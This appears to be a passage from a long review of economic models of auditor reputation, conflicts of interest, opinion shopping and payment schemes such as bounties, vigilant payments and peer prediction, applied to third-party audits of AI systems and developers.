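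Once the public understands this, it expects the auditor to report "safe" whatever the tests show. People still learn later whether the system was safe, but that no longer helps them judge the auditor, because a skilled auditor and an unskilled one would have written the same opinion. If the public were instead 80% sure that the system was dangerous, the same auditor would hide reassuring tests.

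More detailed reports don't solve the problem. Suppose the public expects 10% of attacks to get past a model's safeguards, and an auditor's tests suggest 40%. Because the tests are noisy, the auditor's best estimate is 25%. If readers expect the raw test figure and will judge the auditor by how close the reported figure is to the truth, the auditor does better by reporting 25%. An extreme figure looks like the result of a bad test. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals vary continuously, fully honest reporting is possible only in rare, finely balanced cases.

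Some information may still get through. In *Professional advice* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen find that, for one convenient type of signal, experts can send at most two distinct messages, so they can convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. An auditor would be able to tell the public that there is more or less reason to worry than it thought, but could not credibly say how much. If the public already feels sure enough about the answer, the auditor cannot convey even the direction.

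Asking more auditors helps less than one might hope if they report in turn. Suppose the public is 60% confident that a system is safe, and auditors are right 75% of the time on average. The first auditor reports honestly, since 60% is below 75%. If that report is "safe", public confidence rises to

(0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) ≈ 0.82.

This is above 75%, so the second auditor will write "safe" whatever the tests show, and so will the third. A hundred clean opinions in a row would then give no more information than the first. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that learning also eventually stops in their model with continuous signals, before the public is certain.

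Auditors can face more pressure to agree when skilled ones tend to see the same thing than when their evidence is independent. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which two skilled experts always receive the same signal, while unskilled ones receive unrelated noise. Disagreement therefore suggests that at least one of the two is unskilled, and the second expert may copy the first to avoid that suspicion. If both turn out to be wrong, they share the blame. AI auditors who use the same well-known tests could face similar pressure, though if those tests gave both auditors the same wrong answer, they would agree without copying.

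Auditors who know their own skill have less reason to shade their reports toward what the public already expects. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that better experts in their examples shade less, because they have better grounds for trusting unusual evidence, and that reports always convey some information. If the public expects a final estimate instead of the raw evidence, experts may even exaggerate, since strong opinions are a sign of good information.

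Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested part of this theory in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, participants reported truthfully more often when the state was more uncertain and when their evaluators expected the truth. The experiment also found two patterns that the standard theory does not predict. The results support the basic mechanism, but the participants were not professional auditors with a business to protect.

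*Reputational cheap talk versus prior information* (Vong, 2025) models a decision maker who can act on prior information or on the report of an expert who cares about reputation. The decision maker ignores the expert, however well informed the expert is, only when the prior information is of middling quality. A regulator who already knows very little or a great deal may therefore still learn something from an auditor.

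### Why a respected auditor may be more cautious

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the truth becomes known whatever the expert reports, which may not hold for an AI audit. If an auditor warns against releasing a model and the developer doesn't release it, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm.

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The decision maker always accepts a safe recommendation and accepts a risky one more often if the expert has a good reputation. Only a risky option that goes ahead produces a visible success or failure. Lukyanov and Vlasova discuss medical treatments and policy reforms, but in an audit the risky option would naturally be to release the model and the safe one to hold it back.

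The expert recommends the risky option if its chance of success is at least

L / (G + L),

where G is the reputation gained from a success and L the reputation lost from a failure. With the accuracies used above, an auditor with a reputation of 50% can gain 10 points or lose 30, and so recommends release only when at least 75% confident that it will go well. An auditor with a reputation of 80% can gain about 6 points or lose 30, which raises the required confidence to 84%.

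Lukyanov and Vlasova call this pattern reputational conservatism. It depends on the assumption that as reputation rises, the damage from a failure grows relative to the benefit of a success. That seems plausible for an auditor whose reputation is already near the top and has little room to improve, but they also construct cases in which the relation reverses. They also suggest that respected experts are cautious because decision makers follow their advice more often, which makes failures more visible. In the model, though, this does not affect the threshold, because successes become more visible in the same proportion.

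This result makes track records harder to compare. An auditor who demands 84% confidence will see fewer approved systems fail than one who demands 75%, even if both are equally good at testing. Lukyanov and Vlasova predict that senior advisers will recommend risky choices less often and succeed more often when they do. A low failure rate among approved systems may therefore reflect caution more than skill.

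The model simplifies by leaving a cautious expert's reputation unchanged. If the public knew that respected auditors used warnings to protect themselves, it would presumably start to think less of those who warned every time.

The theories therefore make different predictions about which way an auditor will lean. If the developer releases the model regardless of the audit, Ottaviani and Sørensen's assumption fits better, and auditors lean towards what the public already believes. If a warning stops the release, it also removes the evidence that could prove the auditor wrong, so a respected auditor has reason to warn more readily. Good auditing may then look like excessive caution, and the public can tell the two apart only if the auditor's evidence can be checked another way.

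Auditors may also respond to evidence differently over the years. In a model by Prendergast and Stole that Valsecchi summarises, new experts overreact to fresh evidence to look talented. Later they underreact, because changing their minds suggests that their earlier work was poor. An auditor who has approved three versions of an AI model may hesitate to reject the fourth, even if the fourth does not depend on the other three.

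### An audience that chooses between experts

Competition does not automatically stop experts from giving their own evidence too little weight. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if experts have independent evidence and report at the same time, their incentives are the same whether or not they care how they compare with their rivals. Valsecchi describes another of their models, in which only the forecaster closest to the truth wins a prize. Such a contest can lead forecasters to give their own evidence too much weight, because those who are right with an unusual forecast share the prize with fewer winners.

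Hörner and Onuchic find a kind of competition that gets the balance right. In their model, introduced in the last section, a judge must pick the expert from two speakers, using a rough private reading of the truth. They argue that reputation often matters because somebody will later choose whom to hire or trust. When two speakers look equally credible, that person can choose either, which models where experts simply want a high reputation leave out.

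The judge can use the tie-breaking rule to cancel a quack's incentive to report near the middle. Suppose the truth lies between −1 and 1 and the judge's reading may be off by up to 0.5. A quack who reports 0 passes the judge's check half the time, while one who reports 1 passes only a quarter of the time. If the judge broke ties by coin toss, the quack would win 25% of the time with 0 and 12.5% with 1, and would therefore stay near the middle, as Ottaviani and Sørensen describe.

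If the judge favours the more extreme claim when both pass, a quack who reports 1 and passes wins 83% of the time, against 42% for one who reports 0 and passes. The quack's overall chance of winning is then about 21% with either report, so the quack gains nothing from moderation.

"Extreme" here means only that a claim is less likely to fit what the judge already knows. For example, a hospital might run a small trial of a medical chatbot, then ask two auditors for the chatbot's error rate. If both figures fit the trial's results, the hospital should lean towards the auditor whose figure was less likely to fit them by luck. That could be either the lower or the higher figure.

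The expert still tells the truth when Hörner and Onuchic relax several of their assumptions, for example by letting the judge begin with more faith in one speaker. But in some of these versions the quack leans towards moderate claims and stops making the most extreme ones. Hörner and Onuchic also prove that the judge could not identify the expert more often by arranging a longer debate or committing to a rule in advance.

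Two speakers who both pass are equally likely to be the expert, so the judge loses nothing by favouring the more extreme claim. But this holds only if the judge wants to find the expert. A buyer who would rather hear that the system is safe has a reason to choose between them differently.

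## Reputation when the audited company chooses and pays

A developer that wants to sell an AI system usually prefers a clean audit opinion, so an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a new reason to give one. The auditors in the last two sections often did not know whether the system was safe, but those in this section usually know, or have a good idea, and may not report it. Economists have studied this problem mostly in financial auditing and credit rating. None of the models below concerns AI, so applying them to AI audits is an extrapolation.

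### Same skills, different reputations

*The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) models financial auditors who all have the same skills and costs. A company needs a loan, and its auditor learns for certain whether the company is sound. The auditor has to report a sound company as sound, but can take a bribe to give an unsound one a clean opinion. Such bribes are hard to spot in practice because a client can pay them by buying consulting work from the auditor. An AI developer could perhaps pay one by promising the auditor next year's contract.

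In what McLennan and Park call a two-tier equilibrium, lenders start out trusting some auditors and not others. No auditor in the model is honest by nature. The trusted auditors refuse bribes because they have a valuable reputation to lose, and the rest accept them. An untrusted auditor gains nothing by refusing, because lenders would still not believe its reports even if it turned down every bribe for years.

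Companies have some idea of whether they are sound before they hire an auditor. Those that expect a good result pay more for a trusted auditor, because lenders then offer them cheaper loans, while those that expect a bad one go to an untrusted auditor who will pass them either way.

Whether a trusted auditor refuses a bribe depends on its future fees. Suppose a company will be worth 100 if it succeeds and will owe its lenders 60, which leaves 40 for the auditor and the owners. An unsound company fails half the time. After every failure an investigation reveals what the auditor had found, and an auditor who lied must leave the industry. If money next year is worth 90% of money today, an annual fee of f, starting next year, is worth 9f today. A bribe brings a 50% chance of losing that, so the auditor wants at least 4.5f. The company can offer at most what is left after the fee, 40 − f. The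 auditor therefore refuses if

4.5f ≥ 40 − f, or f ≥ 7.3.

At a fee of 8, the auditor would want 36 to lie, more than the 32 the company can offer. At a fee of 7, the auditor would want 31.5 and the company can offer 33, which is enough. An untrusted auditor who earns 0.5 per audit will lie for 2.25.

In general, a trusted auditor refuses bribes if

f ≥ S / (1 + xδ/(1 − δ)),

where S is the amount left for the auditor and the owners (40 here), x is the chance that a lie comes to light, and δ is the value today of receiving 1 next year. McLennan and Park also read δ as a measure of the auditor's independence, because it shows how much future fees from other clients matter compared with what the present client can offer. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the fee needed to keep the auditor honest rises from 7.3 to 13.3. An AI auditor with only two or three possible clients would be in a similar position.

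The condition depends heavily on x. If only one lie in a hundred came to light, the auditor would need a fee of 36.7 out of the available 40, and few clients would pay that. The investigation also has to distinguish dishonest auditors from unlucky ones, since even sound companies sometimes fail.

AI audits are unlikely to meet this condition fully. A dangerous system may go years without causing visible harm. If it does cause harm, outsiders need to learn what the auditor knew at the time, but most of them would have seen only a summary of the report under the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues propose. An inquiry with access to the auditor's working papers would come much closer to what McLennan and Park assume.

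### When trusted auditors multiply

McLennan and Park argue that honesty can suffer when more auditors earn the public's trust, because the fee a trusted auditor can charge falls. That fee depends on the least eager client that trusted auditors need to fill their time. When there are more trusted auditors, they have to attract companies that are less sure of being sound, and these companies will pay less for an auditor who tells the truth.

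In the same example, suppose that sound companies succeed 90% of the time, that four fifths of companies have about a 50% chance of being sound, and that the chances of the rest are spread evenly from 50% to 100%. If trusted auditors can serve 5% of companies, their least confident client has an 87.5% chance of being sound and will pay about 14.7. If they can serve 15%, the fee drops to 10.7. At 20% the fee is 6.5, which is below the 7.3 needed to keep them honest, so they start to take bribes. Once lenders realise this, a trusted auditor's opinion is worth no more than any other auditor's.

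But as trusted auditors take the better clients, lenders also grow more suspicious of the remaining companies and charge them more, which makes a trusted opinion more valuable. McLennan and Park conclude that this effect is weaker than the opposing one except in unusual circumstances, but their equations don't support such a general claim. If the companies' chances of being sound range evenly from 0% to 100%, the fee in the example rises from about 19 to about 26 as trusted auditors go from serving a tenth of companies to half. The two-tier equilibrium still breaks down once trusted auditors serve more than about 72% of companies, but for a different reason, which is that loans for the remaining companies then cost so much that they can't afford even a small bribe. If untrusted auditors therefore stopped lying, lenders would have reason to trust them, loans would get cheaper, and companies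 could afford bribes again.

In this model, growth in the number of trusted auditors can remove the reward for honesty, depending on the mix of clients. An accreditation scheme that approved many AI auditors at once to lower prices would carry this risk. McLennan and Park think the premium needs a barrier to entry, and note that all the largest accounting firms of their day descended from firms that had expanded nationally early in the twentieth century. Most of the studies they review find that the largest firms charge more than smaller ones, although several do not.

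### An auditor can be too accurate to be popular

Reputation can fail even without bribes. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, study a certifier who charges the same upfront fee whatever the result. Sellers know whether their product is good, but buyers don't. The certifier passes every good product and catches some of the bad ones. Products without a certificate don't sell.

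Suppose there are 40 sellers with good products and 60 with bad ones. A good product is worth 1 to buyers and a bad one is worth nothing. Certification costs the seller 0.2, and the lowest prices that good sellers would accept are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Bouvard and Levy's equations then give the following numbers.

| Bad products the certifier catches | Price of a certified product | Good sellers who apply | Bad sellers who apply | Total customers |
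|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 70% | 0.67 | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| 78% | 0.91 | 28 | 13 | 41 |

Better accuracy always attracts more good sellers, because buyers pay more when they believe the certificate. Up to a point it also attracts more bad sellers, who want the higher price and still have a fair chance of being certified. Beyond that point most of them stay away. The certifier earns the same fee from every applicant, so its profit rises with its reputation for accuracy until that reaches about 71% in this example, then falls.

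A certifier whose reputation is already above the peak therefore has a reason to become less accurate, even if this takes effort. Bouvard and Levy find that it will do so on purpose, to show future bad sellers that they have a chance of being certified. They quote a former senior vice-president of the rating agency Moody's, who described a deliberate strategy of replacing a culture of accurate ratings with one that was "supposed to be 'business-friendly'".

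The result depends on how sellers respond to price. Under other assumptions, profit keeps rising with accuracy. The certifier in the model also can't raise its fee as its reputation improves, though a real certifier might.

Competition between certifiers can raise or lower their accuracy. If each seller may use only one certifier, the more accurate one gets all the customers, because good sellers prefer it and bad sellers must use the same one to be mistaken for good sellers. If sellers can easily collect several certificates, they apply to every certifier. Each certifier then wants to be less accurate than it would be alone, since the others already deter some of the bad sellers.

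In Bouvard and Levy's model, everybody learns the true quality of each product after the sale, which is more information than AI audits provide. The certifier still doesn't stay accurate, because if its reputation is too strict, it uses its visible mistakes to advertise that it is lenient. In AI, developers may learn which auditors are strict long before the public does. A developer with weak safeguards might avoid the team best known for getting around safeguards. Since developers can often sell a model without any audit, some might skip the audit.

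### Shopping for a clean opinion

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays the agency and often sees the rating before anyone else. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, describe two fees, one for assessing the borrower and another for publishing the rating. On a new bond issue of $200 million, the rating would typically cost $80,000 to $100,000. A borrower who dislikes the rating can decline to publish it and ask another agency.

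*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which clients pay a credit rating agency only if they publish its rating. An agency that sees signs of trouble therefore has to choose between an honest rating that the client may reject and an inflated one that earns the fee. If a highly rated investment defaults, the agency's reputation suffers.

Suppose half of all investments are bad, a rating agency's evidence is right 80% of the time, and bad investments default 25% of the time. When the evidence indicates a bad investment, the chance of default is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%. If a default would do 100 worth of damage to the agency's reputation, the expected loss from inflating the rating is 20, and the agency will inflate it for any fee above that. In a boom, when perhaps only 5% of bad investments default, a fee above 4 is enough. Bolton and colleagues also expect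 more inflation when more investors take ratings at face value and when the client brings in a lot of business. Most AI auditors would depend on such large clients, because so few companies develop frontier models.

Clients can gain from shopping for an auditor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a system is dangerous and each auditor has a 20% chance of missing the danger. A developer that hires one auditor gets a clean opinion 20% of the time. If it hires five who make independent mistakes and publishes only the best result, it gets at least one clean opinion 67% of the time. Now suppose readers start out 80% confident that the system is safe and know that safe systems always pass. A clean opinion should raise their confidence to 95% if the developer hired only one auditor, but only to 86% if it could have hired up to five. Readers who don't know about the other audits will trust the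 opinion too much.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) finds that clients have more incentive to shop for ratings when the product is more complex. Agencies give similar ratings to simple products, so a client gains little by asking several. Their ratings of complex products differ more, and the client can pick the highest. AI audits seem similar to ratings of complex products, since auditors may disagree about a system's safety even when they agree on its test scores.

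Bolton and colleagues find that two competing agencies often serve investors worse than a monopoly would, because the client can hide the worse of the two ratings. Investors could learn more from two ratings than from one if they saw both. If clients pay in advance, agencies lose the incentive to inflate ratings, but clients can still shop for the best one. Bolton and colleagues therefore also want agencies to disclose every rating a client commissions. They warn that an agency paid in advance may put less work into accuracy, so someone may have to check its methods.

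Reputation can restrain inflated ratings in this model only if investors later see defaults and remember who gave the high rating. Bonds suit this fairly well because they have payment dates and anyone can see a missed payment. A clean opinion on an AI system has no set date when readers can see whether it was right. To detect opinion shopping, readers also need to know which opinions the client left unpublished. AI auditors could disclose this before any harm occurs, for example through a public register of every audit a developer commissions, which need not reveal anything dangerous.

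### What else the auditor has to lose

The auditor's other sources of income can also affect its honesty. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, find that fear for its reputation is enough to keep a rating agency honest if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. The agency gains from being lax only on the complex products, but losing investors' trust also hurts the rest of its business.

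When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. Investors more readily believe inflated ratings from an agency with a good name, although such an agency also has more to lose. As Bolton and colleagues summarise the model, an agency may build up its reputation with accurate ratings, exploit it by issuing inflated ones, and then start again. A good past record is therefore weak evidence that the next opinion will be honest.

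The threat of losing its reputation deters a rating agency from inflating ratings only if investors can eventually recognise an inflated rating, presumably by seeing more defaults than it implied. They also have to recognise it before the agency has collected years of fees. With AI audits, there is such evidence only when a failure shows up quickly and others can trace it to something the auditor should have reported.

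A firm that earns most of its money from ordinary security testing, where clients can confirm the flaws it finds, might have more to lose from a dishonest AI audit than a specialist firm whose income comes from a few AI developers. But the security firm may also know less about AI, so the auditor with the strongest reason to be honest may not be the one most able to reach the right conclusion.

### When readers buy the opinion

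The people who rely on an audit opinion could pay for it themselves. Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2013), in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, note that investors who hire the certifier can directly reward it for accuracy and punish it for mistakes. An auditor hired by investors gains nothing by pleasing the company, unless it also wants the company as a client. In McLennan and Park's terms, an unsound company could no longer pick an auditor known to take bribes, but it could still try to bribe the one investors picked.

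According to Xu and colleagues, a group of insurance companies supported Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products, for its first three and a half decades and used its findings to design and price their policies. Rating agencies also started by selling their work to investors. Jeon and Lovo report that the agencies switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, partly because fast photocopiers let investors read a rating book without buying it. Any group of readers who paid for AI audits would face the same problem, because a hospital that pays for an honest opinion of a medical model helps every other hospital, and each would prefer that another one paid.

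Readers don't always want accuracy either. Jeon and Lovo describe a "regulatory license" view, in which ratings are valuable because rules make it cheaper for banks, insurers and funds to hold highly rated bonds. An investor who needs the label may be happy with a lenient rating. If the law protected any hospital that used an audited AI model, some hospitals might look for the most lenient auditor. An insurer is a better buyer because it has to pay for accidents when the audit is wrong. McLennan and Park suggest requiring companies to buy audit insurance, with the insurer choosing the auditor. But when harm is rare, even an insurer learns slowly which auditors are good.

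Changing who pays for an audit also does not give the auditor access to the developer's systems. Early rating agencies could collect much of their information from published railway accounts, but an AI auditor needs the developer to open its systems. The audit's readers can insist on this only if the developer needs their business or approval.

Who pays the auditor may matter less than who has more bargaining power. Underwriters Laboratories began charging manufacturers in 1935, and Xu and colleagues write that manufacturers never gained much power over it, perhaps because it was close to a monopoly. They think the rating agencies' switch to charging borrowers might also have been harmless if the balance of power had not shifted in the 1990s. New financial products then made agencies more likely to disagree, which encouraged borrowers to shop for favorable ratings. Borrowers also designed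 products that only just met the agencies' published criteria, offered the agencies consulting contracts, and hired away their staff at much higher salaries. AI developers could use the same tactics with their auditors.

Legal penalties do not necessarily repair the market. In Xu and colleagues' model, companies must have an audit and auditors compete for their business, so fining auditors who fail to detect false statements raises the price of every audit without improving accuracy. Fining managers who make false statements does improve accuracy. Both fines require someone to discover the falsehood later, but a developer's false statement about its own tests may be easier to prove than an auditor's failure to find a danger.

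### How far reputation can go

The best theoretical case for relying on reputation is that an auditor's opinion is worth buying only if people believe it. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley model a market in which the need to be believed leads agencies to make sound assessments even though borrowers pay them. They accept that some distortion will always remain, because clients need not reveal ratings they dislike. Rothenberg (2016), in *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards*, finds that the fear of losing future clients can be enough to make an auditor do costly work. The history of Underwriters Laboratories suggests that a certifier can take money from the companies it judges and stay independent. An AI auditor in the same position, whose approval every hospital and insurer demanded, could resist a developer's pressure more easily than one of ten competing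 auditors could.

The reputation argument is strongest when mistakes come to light often and quickly. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of a reputation depends on economic conditions such as fees and the probability of default, so the same rating agency may be careful in one year and lax in another. For AI audits, the chance of exposure is probably low most of the time. In McLennan and Park's example, a low chance of exposure pushes the fee needed to keep an auditor honest close to the whole amount available. Reputation alone therefore looks inadequate, at least for opinions about rare disasters. It should work better for claims that another team can soon test.

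An auditor's fear for its reputation can even cause it to misreport. *The Auditor's Slippery Slope* analyses a two-period model in which the auditor cares only about its reputation, and shows how a scheming manager can still lead it to report falsely. One possible reason is the reluctance, described by Prendergast and Stole, to contradict one's earlier work.

People may also respond to the threat of exposure by choosing safer lies. Tergiman and Villeval (2020), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, ran an experiment in which the other side could later detect some lies but never prove others. Participants with a reputation to protect told fewer detectable lies and more deniable ones, and were no more honest overall. An AI auditor under similar pressure would take a risk by inventing a test score, because someone might rerun the test. It would be much safer to leave out the most worrying test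 and truthfully report that the others found no evidence of danger.

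## Paying auditors when their quality cannot be seen

If reputation does not reward auditors for skill, a government could pay them for it. But if the government cannot tell who is skilled and pays everyone the same, unskilled auditors still do better than skilled ones, as they did when all fees rose. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) look for a payment rule that works even when the government cannot tell them apart. Unlike most of the theory in the last three sections, their model was built for AI audits.

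### Auditors, companies and a race

The model has a government, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The government lets a company deploy an advanced system only if it has an auditor. Auditors move first and decide whether to invest in skill, meaning better tools and staff. Skill costs 1 for each company audited. Skilled auditors catch unsafe conduct 60% of the time, while unskilled auditors never catch it.

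The companies see how skilled their auditor is before they decide whether to take precautions. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only if their auditor is skilled. The government cannot see the auditor's skill, but a developer plausibly could, since its engineers watch the auditor work.

Companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips precautions works faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. If an auditor catches the company, it must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

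In the paper's main example, the prize is worth 100 per unit of time, skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, and an unsafe winner suffers a disaster 60% of the time. A safe company racing another safe one wins half the time and pays 1 for precautions, so it expects 49. If it skips precautions under an unskilled auditor, it beats its safe rival and avoids disaster 40% of the time, so it expects 0.4 × 150 = 60. Under a skilled auditor, it escapes detection only 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time it has to slow down, and then wins one race in three. Its expected payoff falls to

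0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 100/3 = 44,

which is less than it would get by being safe.

In what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, companies left to themselves cut corners, although they would do better as a group if none did. At this speed advantage, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to 78%.

Bova and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players mostly copy what works for others instead of working out the best strategy in advance. Occasionally an auditor or a company tries a different strategy at random. Others compare their payoff with a randomly chosen peer's and are more likely to copy the peer the further ahead it is. These random changes are so rare in the model that each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so nearly all the time the auditors all share one strategy and the companies all share one of their own. With two strategies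 for auditors and three for companies, the market has six possible states, and the model gives the share of time it spends in each.

### Bounties and vigilant payments

The government can pay auditors only for the unsafe conduct they catch, which is called an adversarial incentive. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) called it a "bounty" in an earlier version of the paper. Alternatively, the government can use a vigilant incentive, which pays every auditor and takes the money back if it later emerges that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn the following amounts.

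| What the companies do | Bounty, skilled auditor | Bounty, unskilled auditor | Vigilant, skilled auditor | Vigilant, unskilled auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a skilled auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because the companies in the last row behave well under a skilled auditor, who then has nobody to catch and loses the 1 spent on skill. Raising the bounty to 1,000 would not help, since the auditor still would not collect it.

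Suppose the market starts with skilled auditors and unsafe companies. The companies soon start acting safely. The auditors, who no longer earn any bounties, stop paying for skill, and the companies become unsafe again. The market then stays in this state almost permanently, with auditors who catch nothing. Bova and colleagues warn that such auditors give a false impression of safety.

The vigilant payment rewards an auditor whose clients behave well. In the last row, a skilled auditor earns 0.2, while an unskilled one loses the payment and earns nothing. In the dilemma zone, the most common state is now that auditors are skilled and companies behave well because of it.

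The first row of the table shows why this is not the only state. If companies are safe whatever the auditor does, an unskilled auditor keeps 1.2 and a skilled one keeps only 0.2. Auditors then let their skills lapse until some company notices and starts cutting corners again. In this model, deterrence works only as long as companies would misbehave without it.

The minimum payment follows from the last row. Let g be the payment and p the probability that an unskilled auditor catches an unsafe company. A skilled auditor earns g − 1. An unskilled one keeps the payment with probability p², presumably because both companies in the race are unsafe and the auditor has to catch both. Skill is therefore worth buying if

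g − 1 > gp², or g > 1 / (1 − p²).

If unskilled auditors catch no unsafe companies, the payment only has to exceed the cost of skill, which is 1. If they catch half of them, the payment has to exceed 1.33, because unskilled auditors then lose it less often.

Bova and colleagues also test a mixture of the two payments. Auditing survives if 10% of the money goes to bounties but collapses at 20%. They conclude that bounties weaken vigilant incentives, but auditing may collapse simply because the vigilant payment falls below the minimum of 1. Taking 20% from a payment of 1.2 leaves 0.96, while taking 10% leaves 1.08. A government that added a small bounty on top of a sufficient vigilant payment might do no harm.

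The warning about bounties also applies to reputation. Finding evidence of danger may be the best sign of an auditor's skill, but if auditors gain trust, and therefore work, mainly by exposing unsafe companies, their reputation works like a bounty. An auditor whose presence keeps companies honest gains nothing for doing so, and one who has found nothing is tempted to exaggerate.

Software companies already pay bounties to researchers who report security flaws, apparently with good results. Bova and colleagues think these bounties work because the company itself offers the reward and expects no punishment when someone claims it. If a regulator penalised companies for what bounty hunters found, the companies would have a reason to adapt their behaviour to the hunters.

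### Too much auditing

Skilled auditors can also slow companies down when the danger is too small to justify it, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation. High payment makes this more likely, because auditors then stay skilled even where they cannot change what companies do. A high detection rate also makes overregulation more likely. Of the detection rates Bova and colleagues compare, about 60% brings companies' behaviour closest to what society prefers.

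The basic model's account of what society prefers depends on the questionable assumption that a disaster makes the unsafe company lose its prize but harms nobody else. The paper's illustration for large language models assumes a disaster risk of around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage. Under the model's rules, society would want companies to slow down only if the risk exceeded 75%, so auditing is mostly a hindrance. Few people would accept a 50% risk of disaster for faster development if they could be among the victims.

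Bova and colleagues therefore extend their model to include harm to outsiders. When that harm equals 20% of the benefit of having the new technology early, auditing improves welfare much more, and when the harm is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern. This second version of the model seems more relevant to the AI catastrophes that people worry about most.

The paper also compares private auditors with a government that inspects companies itself. If the government detects unsafe conduct as often as private auditors do, it deters every company in the dilemma zone, while private auditors deter nearly all of them. But the government keeps inspecting companies when the risk is low, and the resulting overregulation is much worse. Private auditors stop investing in skill where they cannot deter anyone, and so do better overall "because they can fail".

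This comparison is a little unfair to governments. The government in the model never adjusts its own inspections, even though the vigilant scheme requires it to find out which auditors missed something. A government with that information could presumably also learn where inspections were wasted. Bova and colleagues say that private auditing should complement government monitoring and cannot replace it.

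In the model, auditing has smaller benefits with 10 AI companies than with 50, and the number of companies that build frontier systems is closer to 10. The model also assumes that companies don't choose their auditors. If they could, they would prefer unskilled ones. A field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in the next section, took that choice away from companies.

### When missed failures stay hidden

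The vigilant payment works only if the government discovers what auditors missed, and Bova and colleagues assume it always does. A simple extension, not in their paper, shows how much depends on this assumption.

Suppose that unsafe conduct the auditor missed comes to light with probability q. If companies are safe only under skilled auditors, a skilled auditor has nothing to miss and still earns g − 1. An unskilled auditor now keeps the payment whenever nobody finds out, and expects (1 − q)g. Skill is worth buying if

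g − 1 > (1 − q)g, or qg > 1.

With a payment of 1.2, the share of missed failures that surface, q, must exceed 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If only half surface, the payment must exceed 2. If one in ten surfaces, the government must pay more than 10, which is ten times what the skill costs.

Fining auditors who lose the payment would make the scheme cheaper. With a fine of F, the condition becomes q(g + F) > 1. If the payment is 1.2 and one failure in ten surfaces, the fine would have to exceed 8.8. Bova and colleagues find in their model that a large enough penalty removes nearly all unskilled auditing. They add that skilled auditors may leave the market if they also risk a large fine.

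Skilled auditors may well lose the payment too, because some dangers are beyond any available test. Suppose the government wrongly takes the payment back from skilled auditors 10% of the time and rightly takes it back from unskilled ones 90% of the time. The incentive to be skilled comes only from the difference between these rates, 80 percentage points, so the payment has to exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25, and 1.2 is no longer enough. Bova and colleagues want auditors to lose the money only for failures they should have detected, which requires difficulty validation as well as state validation.

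The payment must also be higher when missed failures take longer to surface. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, losing a payment in five years counts only 59% as much as losing it now. The payment then has to be about 1.7, even if every missed failure eventually surfaces.

The probability q that unsafe conduct comes to light may still be much higher than the chance of a disaster, because a whistleblower, a leaked document or an inspection can reveal the conduct before anyone is hurt. An employee may reveal that a company falsely told its auditor it had run a safety test, but if the company and auditor both overlooked a rare danger, nobody may know until it causes harm. Vigilant payments should therefore work better for audits of what companies do than for opinions about remote risks.

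### Comparing auditors with one another

Peer prediction, proposed by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser in 2005, is designed to reward accurate reports without checking them against the truth. Several people assess the same thing independently, and each one's pay depends on how well their report predicts what another reports. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, illustrates the method with academic peer review. A good paper should get mostly favourable reviews and a bad one mostly unfavourable ones, so a journal editor who cannot judge the paper can still use each review to assess the others.

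Paying auditors to agree with each other would not make them honest. Suppose everyone thinks a system is 80% likely to be safe, and two auditors have tests that are right 75% of the time. If the first auditor's tests point to danger, there is only a 46% chance that the second auditor's tests will too, so the first auditor is more likely to agree with the second by writing "safe".

Peer prediction corrects for this by turning each report into a forecast. If the first auditor writes "dangerous", the organiser records a forecast that the second will report danger with a probability of 46%. If the first auditor writes "safe", the recorded forecast is 29%. One common rule then pays

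1 − (f − x)²,

where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the second auditor reports danger and 0 if not. An auditor whose tests pointed to danger expects 0.751 for writing "dangerous" and 0.720 for writing "safe", so honesty pays. In the earlier model of reputation, an auditor with the same evidence wrote "safe".

To calculate these forecasts, the organiser must know how accurate the tests are and what the auditors believed beforehand, which the method assumes was the same for all of them. Nobody knows these things with any confidence for a new kind of AI system. The reward for testing is also small. An auditor who tests and reports honestly expects 0.780 points, against 0.769 for one who skips the tests and writes "safe". To cover the cost of testing, a full point would have to be worth about 92 times that cost.

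Collusion is a more serious problem. If both auditors write "safe" every time without testing anything, each earns 0.917, more than they would earn by being honest. They don't need a secret agreement to do this, because once each expects the other to write "safe", neither gains by doing anything else.

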